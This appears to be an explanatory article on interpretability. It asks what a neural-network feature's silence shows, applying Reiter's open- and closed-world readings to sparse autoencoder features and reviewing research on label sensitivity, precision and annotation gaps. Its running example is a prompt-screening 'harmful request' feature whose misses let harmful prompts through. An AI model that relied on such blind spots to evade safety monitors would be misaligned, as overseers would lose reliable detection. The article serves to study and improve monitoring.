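# How to read claims that a model's internal feature represents something: open-world, closed-world and default readings

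## Features, labels and two ways to read missing information

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers often find a part of the network that gives one number for each input, look at the inputs on which that number is high, and attach a short description such as "French text" or "harmful request". They then write that the part represents French text or harmful requests. People can tell from the description what to expect of an input when the number is high, but seldom what to conclude when it is zero.

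Suppose that a company screens the prompts to its chatbot with a feature labelled "harmful request", and the feature does not activate on a new prompt. One engineer concludes that the prompt is harmless and lets it through. A second objects that the feature activates on some harmful requests but nobody has shown that it activates on all of them, so the lack of activation doesn't show whether this prompt is harmful. A third presumes that the prompt is harmless unless other evidence suggests otherwise. All three have the same label and the same activation of zero, but they disagree about how to read missing information. The first engineer uses the closed-world reading and the second uses the open-world reading, both of which database researchers defined exactly in the 1970s. The third uses a default reading.

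### From activations to features

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. A neuron is one position in such a list. A direction is a set of weights, one for each position, and its output on a token is the weighted sum of the list. "Unit" here means any part of a network that outputs one number for an input, whether a neuron, a direction or a learned feature. A unit is active on an input when its output is above its threshold, and silent otherwise.

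Single neurons would be the easiest units to label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an ideal case in which a neuron's output is large whenever the current word is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and changing that output shifts the model's text towards or away from blue things. Researchers could infer from a near-zero output that the current word isn't "blue", because the description covers the inputs that leave the neuron inactive as well as those that activate it. Many neurons instead respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and one in an image network that responds to the faces of cats and the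 fronts of cars.

One likely cause is superposition. *A is for Absorption* (2024) explains that a model can represent far more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept its own direction and lets the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm when few concepts occur at once, but it means that each neuron contributes to many directions.

Bricken and colleagues show another cause with a small calculation. Take a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of text, A, B, C and D, each with its own next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly after A and assigns equal probability to three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers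 the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires on two kinds of text.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite the activations in more readable terms. Its encoder turns the list of activations x into a longer list f, with one number for each feature:

f = ReLU(Wx + c)

Here W is a table of learned weights, c is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original activations from the features:

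x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is the direction that belongs to one feature, and b is a constant. Here "feature" means one unit of a sparse autoencoder, which some papers call a latent. Barez and colleagues use "feature" more broadly, for any structure in the activations that corresponds to a concept. An autoencoder's dictionary is its whole set of features. Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses an encoder and a decoder of the same form.

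Training makes the following sum as small as possible, on average over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the total feature output. It pushes most features to zero on any given token. Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but that number does not change when an output changes slightly, so it gives training no slope to follow. Researchers also fix each direction's length at 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by halving every output and doubling the length of every direction, without turning off any features.

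The penalty affects what a zero means, because it can make a feature output zero even when its direction is weakly present in the activation. In the simplest case, there is one feature, and the activation contains its direction with strength s. If the feature outputs f, the error is (s − f)² and the penalty is λf. Their sum is smallest at f = s − λ/2 when s is larger than λ/2, and at f = 0 otherwise. With λ = 1, a direction present at strength 2 gives an output of 1.5, and one present at strength 0.4 gives an output of 0. Real encoders only approximate this optimum, but the low outputs are a well-known fault called shrinkage.

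Newer designs avoid shrinkage and use other rules to determine which features are active and which are silent. In a JumpReLU autoencoder, each feature has its own learned threshold, and outputs above it pass through unchanged. A top-k autoencoder keeps the k largest outputs on each token and sets the rest to zero. A feature can then be silent because k other features had larger outputs, so its silence depends partly on what else is in the text.

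### How a feature gets its label

This training uses no labels for harm, French or any other concept. Researchers label a feature afterwards by running a large collection of text through the model and the autoencoder, finding the passages on which the feature has its highest outputs, and asking a person or another language model what those passages have in common. Barez and colleagues describe automated pipelines that do this for whole dictionaries.

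The procedure uses only the passages that activate the feature most strongly. If these are all requests for instructions on making weapons, "harmful request" and "request for weapon instructions" are both fair summaries. A request for help with a fraud would distinguish between the two labels, but if it doesn't activate the feature, the person who writes the label never sees it.

Some methods do consider inputs that activate a neuron weakly or not at all. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) studied an image network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. For each of the 64 neurons in a late layer, they formed two groups from 1,370 images: those on which the neuron reached at least 80% of its maximum output, and those on which it stayed at or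 below 20%. A reasoning program then searched about 2 million classes from Wikipedia for a description that fits the first group but not the second, and returned "cross_walk" for one neuron.

They tested that label on 186 new images, which they found by searching the web for crosswalks. The neuron was active on 165 of them and silent on 21. It was also active on about 29% of the images that they had found with other search words. Three measures follow from a test like this:

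- *Sensitivity* is the share of inputs containing the concept on which the unit is active, here 165 out of 186, or 88.7%.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of inputs without the concept on which the unit is active, here about 29%.
- *Precision* is the share of active cases that really contain the concept. It depends on how common crosswalks are among the images, so the other two figures do not fix it.

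It is unclear what "active" meant in this test. The paper gives the cut-off as 80% of the neuron's maximum, which is 8.72. But in a further batch of 47 crosswalk images, 43 counted as active while the median output was only 4.13, which is impossible with that cut-off. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, report the same percentages for several other neurons as the share of images with any output above zero. The 21 images that did not count as active therefore probably produced an output of zero. The examples that Dalal and colleagues show are mostly computer-generated, and one is mainly sky with a crosswalk sign.

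A probe starts from a concept rather than a unit. For harmful requests, researchers collect prompts that people have marked as harmful or harmless, record the model's activations on each, and fit a simple classifier to them. The classifier is usually linear, with one weight for each activation and an offset, and it labels a prompt harmful when the weighted sum plus the offset is above zero. Barez and colleagues recommend such supervised methods when the concept is known in advance, and sparse autoencoders for finding out what features exist. The difference matters when interpreting a negative result, because a probe is trained on examples marked harmless, while a feature's zero is a by-product of reconstruction and the sparsity penalty. A probe's negative result is still only as reliable as its training examples, and the probe can classify a kind of harm missing from them as harmless.

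### Reiter's open and closed worlds

The two readings of missing information come from Raymond Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977), which discusses systems that answer questions by proof. Such a system holds a database of facts and general rules, and accepts any answer that follows logically from them. Questions containing "not" are hard to answer this way, because databases mostly record what is true and leave out what is false.

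Under the open world assumption, the only answers are those that the system can prove from the database as it stands. If it can prove neither a statement nor its negation, the statement is unknown. Under the closed world assumption, failure to find a proof counts as an answer. For every simple positive fact that the database does not prove, the system adds the negation of that fact, and it then answers questions from the enlarged database. In symbols, if DB is the database and P(t) stands for any simple fact, the system adds

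{ not P(t) : DB does not prove P(t) }

Reiter's everyday example is an airline. If no entry shows Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, a clerk concludes that the flight does not connect them. Nobody expects the airline to list every city that each flight does not reach.

His worked example is a small school with four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. The database records who teaches whom:

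| Teacher | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | recorded | recorded | no entry |
| b | no entry | recorded | no entry |
| c | no entry | no entry | recorded |
| d | no entry | no entry | no entry |

If we ask who does not teach B, the open-world reading gives an empty set of answers, which Reiter himself calls counterintuitive. To include c or d, the system would have to prove that they do not teach B, and the database contains no negative statement from which this could follow. The answer excludes a and b because the database lists them as teaching B.

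Four teachers and three students make twelve possible pairs, and four of them are on record. Under the closed-world reading, the system first adds the negations of the other eight, including "c does not teach B" and "d does not teach B", so the answer is now {c, d}.

If the question is instead who does teach B, both readings give {a, b}. Reiter proves that the two readings agree on simple positive questions as long as the added negations do not contradict the database. They can contradict it when it contains "either-or" statements. Someone who only asks positive questions will therefore not notice which reading a system uses.

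The closed-world reading saves a lot of writing, since negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones. But Reiter points out that leaving negative facts implicit "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If the school did not know whether a teaches C, it could not use the closed-world reading for that pair, because the empty cell would mean "no". If d joined the school this week and the office has not yet entered d's classes, the table looks the same as before, but the answer {c, d} may be wrong. The table doesn't show whether it is complete, so readers have to learn that from another source, such as a rule that the office enters every class before term begins.

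Reiter thought that most applications met the condition. But according to *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (2020), the open-world reading has become the standard for the Semantic Web, the effort to publish machine-readable facts online, where nobody expects the records to be complete. A compromise is to use the open-world reading in general and the closed-world reading only for the parts where someone vouches that the records are complete.

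People sometimes choose the closed-world reading for convenience. *EvoLearner* (2021), which presents a program that learns logical descriptions of classes from examples, gives three reasons for using it: the competing systems use it, new users may find it less surprising, and it is much faster. These are sensible reasons for software, but none is evidence that the data are complete.

### The same choice for a silent feature

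Reiter wrote about databases, so applying his definitions to features is an inference from them, not one of his results. But the two cases are similar. A sparse autoencoder's output on a prompt amounts to a list of positive entries, where each active feature is taken to mean that its concept is present. Thousands of other features are at zero, and nobody records a separate negative finding for each. The inactive "harmful request" feature corresponds to an empty cell in the school's table. The first engineer reads it as "no harmful request", and the second treats it as unknown.

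For this one concept, Reiter's condition of total knowledge then requires the feature to be active on every prompt that contains a harmful request, at least among the prompts that the company expects to receive. Its sensitivity on those prompts would have to be 100%. The crosswalk neuron had a sensitivity of 88.7%, and anyone who concluded that the 21 images on which it was inactive had no crosswalk would have been wrong about nearly all of them.

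Reiter takes every row in a table to be true, but a unit can be active when its concept is absent, as the crosswalk neuron was on more than a quarter of the other images. His readings also treat a missing row as either "no" or "unknown". If a unit is active in nearly nine in ten cases of its concept, the right reading of its inactivity is somewhere in between, because inactivity makes the concept less likely.

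No published work appears to apply the open-world and closed-world distinction to feature labels by name, but interpretability researchers have raised the question, mostly in other terms. "Sensitivity" is in the titles of *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) and *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), the second of which deals with top-k autoencoders. "Absorption" is one way a feature can fail to fire, in which a more specific feature has taken over a general feature's direction. *What is Missing?* (2026) deals with neurons that a concept suppresses, so that their activity is a sign that the concept is absent.

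The same caution applies to whole dictionaries. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that failing to find a clean feature does not prove that the model lacks the variable, since researchers may have chosen the wrong layer, dictionary size, penalty or data. This is the open-world reading, although the paper does not use that term. An Alignment Forum post, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, questions the plan of checking every feature in a model for safety. That plan depends on a closed-world reading, because a feature missing from the list would never be checked.

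Dalal and colleagues (2024) call sensitivity "recall", a term from information retrieval, and argue that research on neuron labels has looked mostly at recall and too little at how units respond to inputs that don't fit the label. One neuron, labelled "buffet", exceeded 20% of its maximum output on 12.4% of images without a buffet, and they conclude that at most about 12.4% of detections at that level are wrong. That confuses the false-alarm rate with the share of detections that are wrong. If 10 images in 1,000 show a buffet, the neuron will be active on at most 10 images with a buffet and about 123 without one, so more than nine in ten detections will be wrong.

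This group's work also comes closest to knowledge representation, the field that took up Reiter's ideas. The 2023 reasoning program looks for a description that can be proved from the background knowledge for every image in the active group and for no image in the silent group. It does not require proof that a silent image lacks a crosswalk, so an image whose annotations omit the crosswalk counts as an image without one. This is the closed-world reading, applied to the annotations instead of to the neuron. A year later Dalal and colleagues found the annotations of the same image collection too incomplete for measuring false alarms, so they hired online workers to add the missing objects to the annotations of 1,050 images before running the test.

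## Deciding what "represents" asserts, and testing it

People use "this feature represents harmful requests" to describe what the feature's activity shows about a prompt, which prompts activate the feature, or what the model does with the feature afterwards. The first engineer, who lets a prompt through because the feature is inactive, relies on one of these meanings, but most of the evidence that researchers offer for feature labels supports another.

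### Four claims

If X stands for the concept in the label, "the unit represents X" can assert any of the following:

1. *Specificity:* if the unit is active, X is present.
2. *Coverage:* if X is present, the unit is active.
3. *All and only:* the unit is active on all inputs that contain X and on no others, so specificity and coverage both hold.
4. *Use:* the model uses the unit as its carrier of X.

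Every input falls into one of four groups. Specificity and coverage each rule out one of them:

| | X present | X absent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit active | hit | false alarm (ruled out by specificity) |
| Unit silent | miss (ruled out by coverage) | correct silence |

The first engineer follows the rule "if the unit is silent, X is absent". This rule fails only on a miss, which is an input that contains X but leaves the unit silent. Coverage also fails only on misses, so it is sound to infer absence from silence exactly when coverage holds. In symbols, with A for "the unit is active", X → A is equivalent to its contrapositive, not-A → not-X.

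Specificity, A → X, also has a contrapositive: if X is absent, the unit is inactive. This doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know whether X is absent. Inferring that X is absent because the unit is inactive is a fallacy. For example, a feature that is active only on requests for weapon instructions satisfies specificity perfectly under the label "harmful request", but it is inactive on every other kind of harmful request.

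This follows from elementary logic, not from interpretability research, and it holds for any fixed range of inputs. If a feature is active on every harmful request in English but misses many in Finnish, its inactivity shows that an English prompt is harmless but not whether a Finnish one is. Few real units satisfy either claim without exception, so researchers measure how close they come, using precision for specificity and sensitivity for coverage.

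Researchers don't agree on which of these claims a good unit has to satisfy. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that people call a unit monosemantic (having a single meaning) for different reasons. It may fire on a coherent set of inputs, detect a concept reliably, or play one causal role in the computation, and a unit can meet one of these criteria but fail another. The paper argues that only two conditions define the term: the unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting the unit further must not improve the explanation. Neither condition requires the unit to fire on every instance of a human concept, so a unit that is monosemantic in this sense may be inactive when the concept is present.

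### What top-activating examples can show

People usually write labels from strongly activating inputs, which all lie in the top row of the table. However many of these inputs one collects, they can reveal false alarms but not misses, so they test only specificity, and only for strong activations.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, and made two claims about selected features. The first is specificity: the concept is reliably present when the feature is active. The second is close to use: changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour to match. To test specificity, they had a second model rate how well the label fitted about 1,000 activations of each feature. The strongest activations of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature were nearly all references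 to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Whether specificity holds can therefore depend on the threshold for calling a feature active. The ratings covered only text that activated the feature, so they don't measure coverage.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, ranks a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples. Support is moderate if the label predicts the feature's activation on new examples with and without the concept, and stronger if it also survives counterexamples and hard negatives. A hard negative closely resembles an example of the concept but lacks the concept, so it tests for false alarms. Anyone who wants to infer from an inactive feature that the concept is absent also needs hard positives, where one would expect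 misses. For a feature labeled "harmful requests", these could be harmful requests in polite or roundabout wording.

A direct test of coverage produces new inputs that fit the label. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for image networks with an image generator. One neuron had two candidate labels, both derived from images that activated it strongly. Generated pictures of a "curly dense coat" activated the neuron 98% of the time, compared with 26% for pictures of "small round beards". Across the neurons in a late layer of another network, labels from the paper's method averaged 86% and labels from an older method averaged 58%. The paper's method had already used the same kind of test to remove bad labels, which favours it in this comparison.

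*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models and scores several properties of a label separately. "Clarity" is high if sentences that a language model writes from the label activate the unit more than ordinary text does, so it is related to coverage. "Purity" is high if strong activations occur only where the concept is present, so it is related to specificity. One feature in the paper is active on the expression "under someone's belt", but its automatic label was just "belt". Purity was high because the text that activated the feature fit the label. Clarity was low because the label was too vague to produce sentences that activated the feature. Anyone who assumed that a text doesn't mention a belt whenever this feature is inactive would be wrong about texts that mention ordinary belts.

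### Testing the all-and-only claim

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, gave the all-and-only claim an exact form. They treat a label E as a set of strings. "Years between 2000 and 2003" stands for "2000", "2001", "the year before 2002" and so on without end, so in practice they test a finite sample. The label explains neuron a on a collection of inputs Q if, for every input q in Q,

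a(q) > 0 if and only if q belongs to the set for E

Huang and colleagues used this definition to check some of the labels that GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each label had a score, which was the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those GPT-4 predicted from the label. Roughly 1,700 labels scored at least 0.8, and they drew 300 of these at random.

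They looked for misses by having another model list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put each in a sentence. They looked for false alarms by searching a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and having the model judge whether these fitted the label. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

Average sensitivity was 0.64 and average precision was 0.50. The paper reports these figures as a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, because it scores the label as a predictor of the neuron's activity rather than the neuron as a detector of the concept. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56. So even for the labels that had looked best, neurons were on average inactive on more than a third of the inputs that fitted the label, and half of the text that activated them did not fit. A neuron labelled "days of the week"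 was active in a sentence about Wednesday, but it was inactive for Thursday in another sentence and active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

The original scores could be so high because GPT-4 worked from only ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five drawn at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. If none does, the score can be perfect even though the neuron isn't active on 2001.

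A vague label makes it hard to say which inputs should activate the neuron, and we can't count misses until we've decided that. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A feature sometimes misses cases because its label is too broad. In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, discusses a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". With the label "stop", the feature has perfect precision but low sensitivity, since it misses "stop" everywhere else. With the label "'stop' after 'don't'", the same feature has perfect sensitivity but lower precision, because it is also active after "won't". A labeller can often achieve high sensitivity by narrowing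 the label and high precision by broadening it, but under a narrow label, an inactive feature rules out only the narrow concept.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show how this affects scores for labels. Their example is a neuron that is active on pets, and the test set is six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. Four candidate labels then get these scores:

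| Label | Precision | Sensitivity | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both activate the feature and carry the label, divided by the number that do at least one. Like Huang and colleagues, the paper swaps the terms "precision" and "recall", so the table converts them. Precision alone cannot separate "pet" from "animal", and sensitivity alone cannot separate it from "dog" or "cat".

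Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of the scores themselves. The missing-labels test takes a correct set of annotations and deletes each positive one with a probability of one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive annotations to random other inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates a label that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. They tried 18 scores on real vision and language models and on idealized neurons that match a concept perfectly, and counted a score as passing if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in every test. Five passed: F1, intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. The results on real models for some of the 18 were:

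| Score | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when labels are added |
|---|---|---|
| Precision alone | 98.7% of neurons | 0% |
| Sensitivity alone | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, random inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Accuracy is a poor measure of a label because most concepts are rare. If a unit is active on one input in 500 and its label is twice as broad as it should be, the label is wrong on only one input in 500, and accuracy drops from 100% to 99.8%.

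The last row describes the sampling that GPT-4's scores relied on, in which half the test inputs are those with the highest activations and the other half are random. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each. In the earlier example, the unit is active on one input in 500, and the extra-labels test adds the label to another one in 500, on which the unit is inactive. A random sample of 25 has about a 5% chance of including any of these added inputs, so about 95% of the time the sample looks the same under the correct label and the broad one. In effect, the score depends almost wholly on the active inputs, as precision does. EleutherAI criticizes randomly chosen counterexamples for the same reason and proposes using text that activates similar features instead.

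Scores that pass both tests are good for choosing between labels, but they are less useful for interpreting a unit's silence. An F1 of 0.67 can come from a sensitivity of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which means the label never applies when the unit is silent on the tested inputs, or from a sensitivity of 0.5 and a precision of 1, which means the unit misses half of all cases. Anyone who plans to act on silence therefore needs to know the sensitivity separately. Later studies, such as *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, report it for sparse autoencoder features.

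Human evaluations rarely supply that figure. Researchers usually show people highly activating inputs and ask whether the label fits them, which measures only precision. This design is popular partly because nobody has to annotate the inputs on which the feature is inactive. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that had used a score passing both tests.

### A second closed world in the test data

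Every test of this kind requires knowing which inputs contain X. That information usually comes from annotations, which are seldom complete. Researchers who count each unannotated input as lacking X make the same closed-world assumption as the reasoning program of Dalal and colleagues, and this distorts the measurements. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, raise the problem for Network Dissection, an early method that compares the image regions that activate a neuron with regions that people have marked as heads, trees and so on. The method assumes a comprehensive set of concepts with labelled images, which they say is hard to obtain.

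Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 inputs contain X, and that annotators have marked a random 60 of those 100. The unit is active on 90 of the 100 inputs with X and on 10 of the 900 without it. On average, it will be active on 54 of the 60 marked inputs.

| | True value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90/100 = 0.90 | 54/60 = 0.90 |
| Precision | 90/100 = 0.90 | 54/100 = 0.54 |
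| False-alarm rate | 10/900 = 1.1% | 46/940 = 4.9% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

The unit looks much worse than it is because 36 correct activations count as false alarms. If annotators mark a random share r of the inputs with X, measured precision is r times true precision, here 0.6 × 0.9. Measured sensitivity is still correct because the missing annotations remove the same share of hits and misses. This is also why sensitivity does so poorly in the missing-labels test, since a score that random gaps in the annotations don't change can't show that a label is too narrow.

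The result for sensitivity depends on the gaps being random, meaning that among inputs with X, the chance that an input is annotated doesn't depend on whether the unit is active on it. Suppose 100 inputs have X and the unit misses 10 of them, so its true sensitivity is 0.90. If the annotators marked 60 obvious cases and all 10 misses are among the 40 they overlooked, measured sensitivity is 60/60, or 1.00, and the unit's inactivity wrongly looks like conclusive evidence that X is absent. If all 10 misses are among the marked cases, measured sensitivity is 50/60, or 0.83.

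The error can be much larger. If the unit is active on only the 60 obvious cases and annotators mark the same 60, measured sensitivity is still 1.00, but true sensitivity is 0.60. This could realistically happen with a concept like harmful requests, because both people and models recognise blatant ones more easily. A test built from such annotations would support the first engineer's reading and be wrong about the prompts that matter most to the company.

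Tests on generated inputs also rely on incomplete annotations. Researchers who write or generate new examples of X usually compare them with ordinary data and count all of that data as lacking X, but Oikarinen and colleagues point out that some of it will contain X. This doesn't affect sensitivity, which is measured only on the generated examples, but those examples may be unusually typical. EleutherAI notes that a model asked for sentences with "stop" might write only ones with "don't" and never "won't". EleutherAI also had a model write ten sentences for each of 300 feature labels, and a significant share of the labels failed to produce sentences that activated the feature. The labels may have left out necessary context, or the model may have written poor examples.

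One remedy is to measure precision and sensitivity on different data. People can check the inputs that activate the unit, which gives a measure of precision that doesn't depend on old annotations. Sensitivity can then be measured on generated examples. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend a combination of this kind. However, the generated examples may not resemble the inputs the unit will receive in practice.

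The other remedy is to complete the annotations, as Dalal and colleagues did with hired workers, but for rare concepts this takes a lot of checking. In the calculation above, the unit is silent on 900 inputs, 10 of which contain X. Someone who checks 50 of the silent inputs at random has a 56% chance of finding no misses, and may conclude that there are none. Sampling more heavily from inputs that are likely to contain X finds misses faster, but the estimate then has to correct for the uneven sampling.

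### Information that a model encodes and information that it uses

A unit could be active on exactly the inputs with X and still have no effect on the model's output. Researchers therefore distinguish information that a model encodes, which an observer can read off its activations, from information that it uses to produce its output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) divide the inference from encoding to use into two steps. An observer must first show that changing the information changes the model's behaviour, and then show what function the component serves, since several accounts of that function may predict the same change.

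The information a probe can read from a layer can differ widely from the information there that affects the output. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examines how a language model represents the expertise of the person it is talking to. A probe reads this most accurately at layer 8, but changing the activations has no effect on the output until near layer 36. The result comes from one model and 28 base conversations. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations for the parts of the image that contain objects changes the answer, although probes recover little of the count from them. In the final layer, probes recover the count well from those parts, but swapping their activations no longer changes the answer.

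The gap also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tests relations such as the one between a category and its members. A linear method recovers these relations with reasonable accuracy in all four models, but in Qwen3 14B the directions it finds only weakly control which words the model predicts. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces the point in its title to a 2021 technique called amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found and measures how the model's behaviour changes. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model needed the information.

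Huang and colleagues tested both when a neuron is active and whether the model uses it. To test use, they gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's output with the value it has when the year is 2000. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 labels. On most tasks, those neurons had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons with number labels had somewhat more effect, but still far less than neurons found by a simple search for activity that tracks the concept.

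Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer in the predicted way. Replacing whole layers of neurons did change it as predicted, so the model had the information and used it, but spread it over hundreds of neurons or more. They note that some untried task could always turn out to succeed, though each failure makes the label less credible.

Features of sparse autoencoders do better than neurons, but not well enough to assume that the model uses them. Puri and colleagues' "faithfulness" score is the largest increase in text about the concept that they could cause by changing a unit's activation. It runs from 0 (no increase) to 1 (every continuation contains the concept). In one layer of Gemma 2, a small open model, the average was about 0.01 for neurons and 0.17 for features.

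A successful intervention can mislead too. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case, first published in 2024, in which researchers edit a model's activations along one direction. Part of that direction tracks the concept but has no connection to the output, while another part can affect the output but is normally dormant. The edit feeds the concept's signal into the dormant part, which changes the answer through a pathway the model does not normally use.

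With sparse autoencoders there is a further trap. If researchers replace the activations x with a reconstruction from edited features, they also throw away whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and the model may be reacting to that loss. They can avoid this by adding only the intended change. To move one feature with direction d from output f to f′, they set

x′ = x + (f′ − f)d

The effects of removing a component need careful interpretation, whether or not behavior changes, because the rest of the system reacts. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that when researchers switch off part of a language model, later parts can partly compensate, so a component that the model normally uses may appear dispensable. They also give an example from zebra finches of the opposite error, in which a part appears necessary when it isn't. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops a bird from singing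 properly, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits that depended on the region.

Even with good evidence that a model uses a feature to represent harmful requests, the feature's inactivity does not prove that a prompt is harmless. If nothing else in the model represents harmful requests, an inactive feature shows that the model has not detected one, but the prompt may still contain one. If other parts of the model also represent them, the model may have detected a harmful request even though this feature is inactive. Researchers can test for this by switching the feature off on prompts that contain harmful requests. If the model still treats the prompts as harmful, something else in the model can represent the concept, and the engineer cannot conclude from an inactive feature that the model has detected nothing harmful.

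## Why a feature can be silent when the concept is present

Suppose the "harmful request" feature is inactive on a prompt that plainly asks for something harmful. The model may not represent the concept in the activations that the engineer reads, the autoencoder may assign that content to other features, or the output may not exceed the feature's threshold. The engineer needs to know the cause, because some causes affect a single prompt and others affect a whole class of prompts.

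### The wrong layer or token

When a feature's activation is zero, the simplest explanation is that the concept is absent, which a person can usually check by reading the input. If the concept is present, the next step is to train a probe on the same layer and run it on the same token. If the probe detects the concept, the activations contain information that the feature doesn't capture. If it doesn't, the information may be at another layer or token, or the model may not represent it at all.

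Language models read from left to right, so the activations at one token can't reflect the words after it. If a request turns harmful only in its last sentence, the activations at earlier tokens can't reflect that harm. Information also moves between tokens. In *A is for Absorption*, researchers asked the language model Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words and changed its activations at different layers. Up to about layer 17, the answer depended on the activations at the word itself. After that, changes at the word had little effect because the model had already copied the letter to the last token of the prompt.

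One remedy is to read the feature at every token, but this adds false alarms. If errors are independent, a feature that is wrongly active on one token in 1,000 will be wrongly active at least once in about 39% of 500-token prompts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰).

### Thresholds and competition

A feature can also respond to the concept too weakly to count as active. You can check for this by reading its value before the threshold is applied (Wx + c in the notation used earlier). A value just below the threshold suggests this cause, and so does a feature that switches on when someone states the same request more bluntly. In a top-k autoencoder, the threshold is the k-th largest of these values on that token.

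A common variant, batch top-k, sets a budget for a whole batch of tokens. With B tokens and an average of K active features per token, training keeps the B × K largest outputs in the batch (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*). Larger outputs on unrelated text can therefore silence a feature during training. When the autoencoder is in use, a feature's output is instead compared with a single fixed threshold. Researchers choose that threshold to keep the average number of active features on target, so it isn't tuned to detect any particular concept.

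Letting more features be active finds more of the weak occurrences of a concept but lowers precision. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) measured this in *SynthSAEBench* using artificial activations built from 16,384 known concepts, so they knew exactly which features should have been active. Sensitivity rose and precision fell as the average number of active features grew. When they varied the concepts' strength more, F1 fell for every design they tested, because weak occurrences look much like the overlap between other concepts' directions.

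### Absorption in a model with four concepts

Absorption can silence a feature even when the concept is clearly present, whereas weak signals occur in borderline cases. Absorption happens when one concept implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S".

The toy model in *A is for Absorption* has four artificial concepts, each with its own direction in a 50-dimensional space. The directions are at right angles to each other. One concept, the parent, occurs in 25% of inputs, and the other three occur in 5% each. Each input is the sum of the directions of the concepts that occur in it. The researchers trained an autoencoder with four features on 100 million such inputs. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one feature for each concept.

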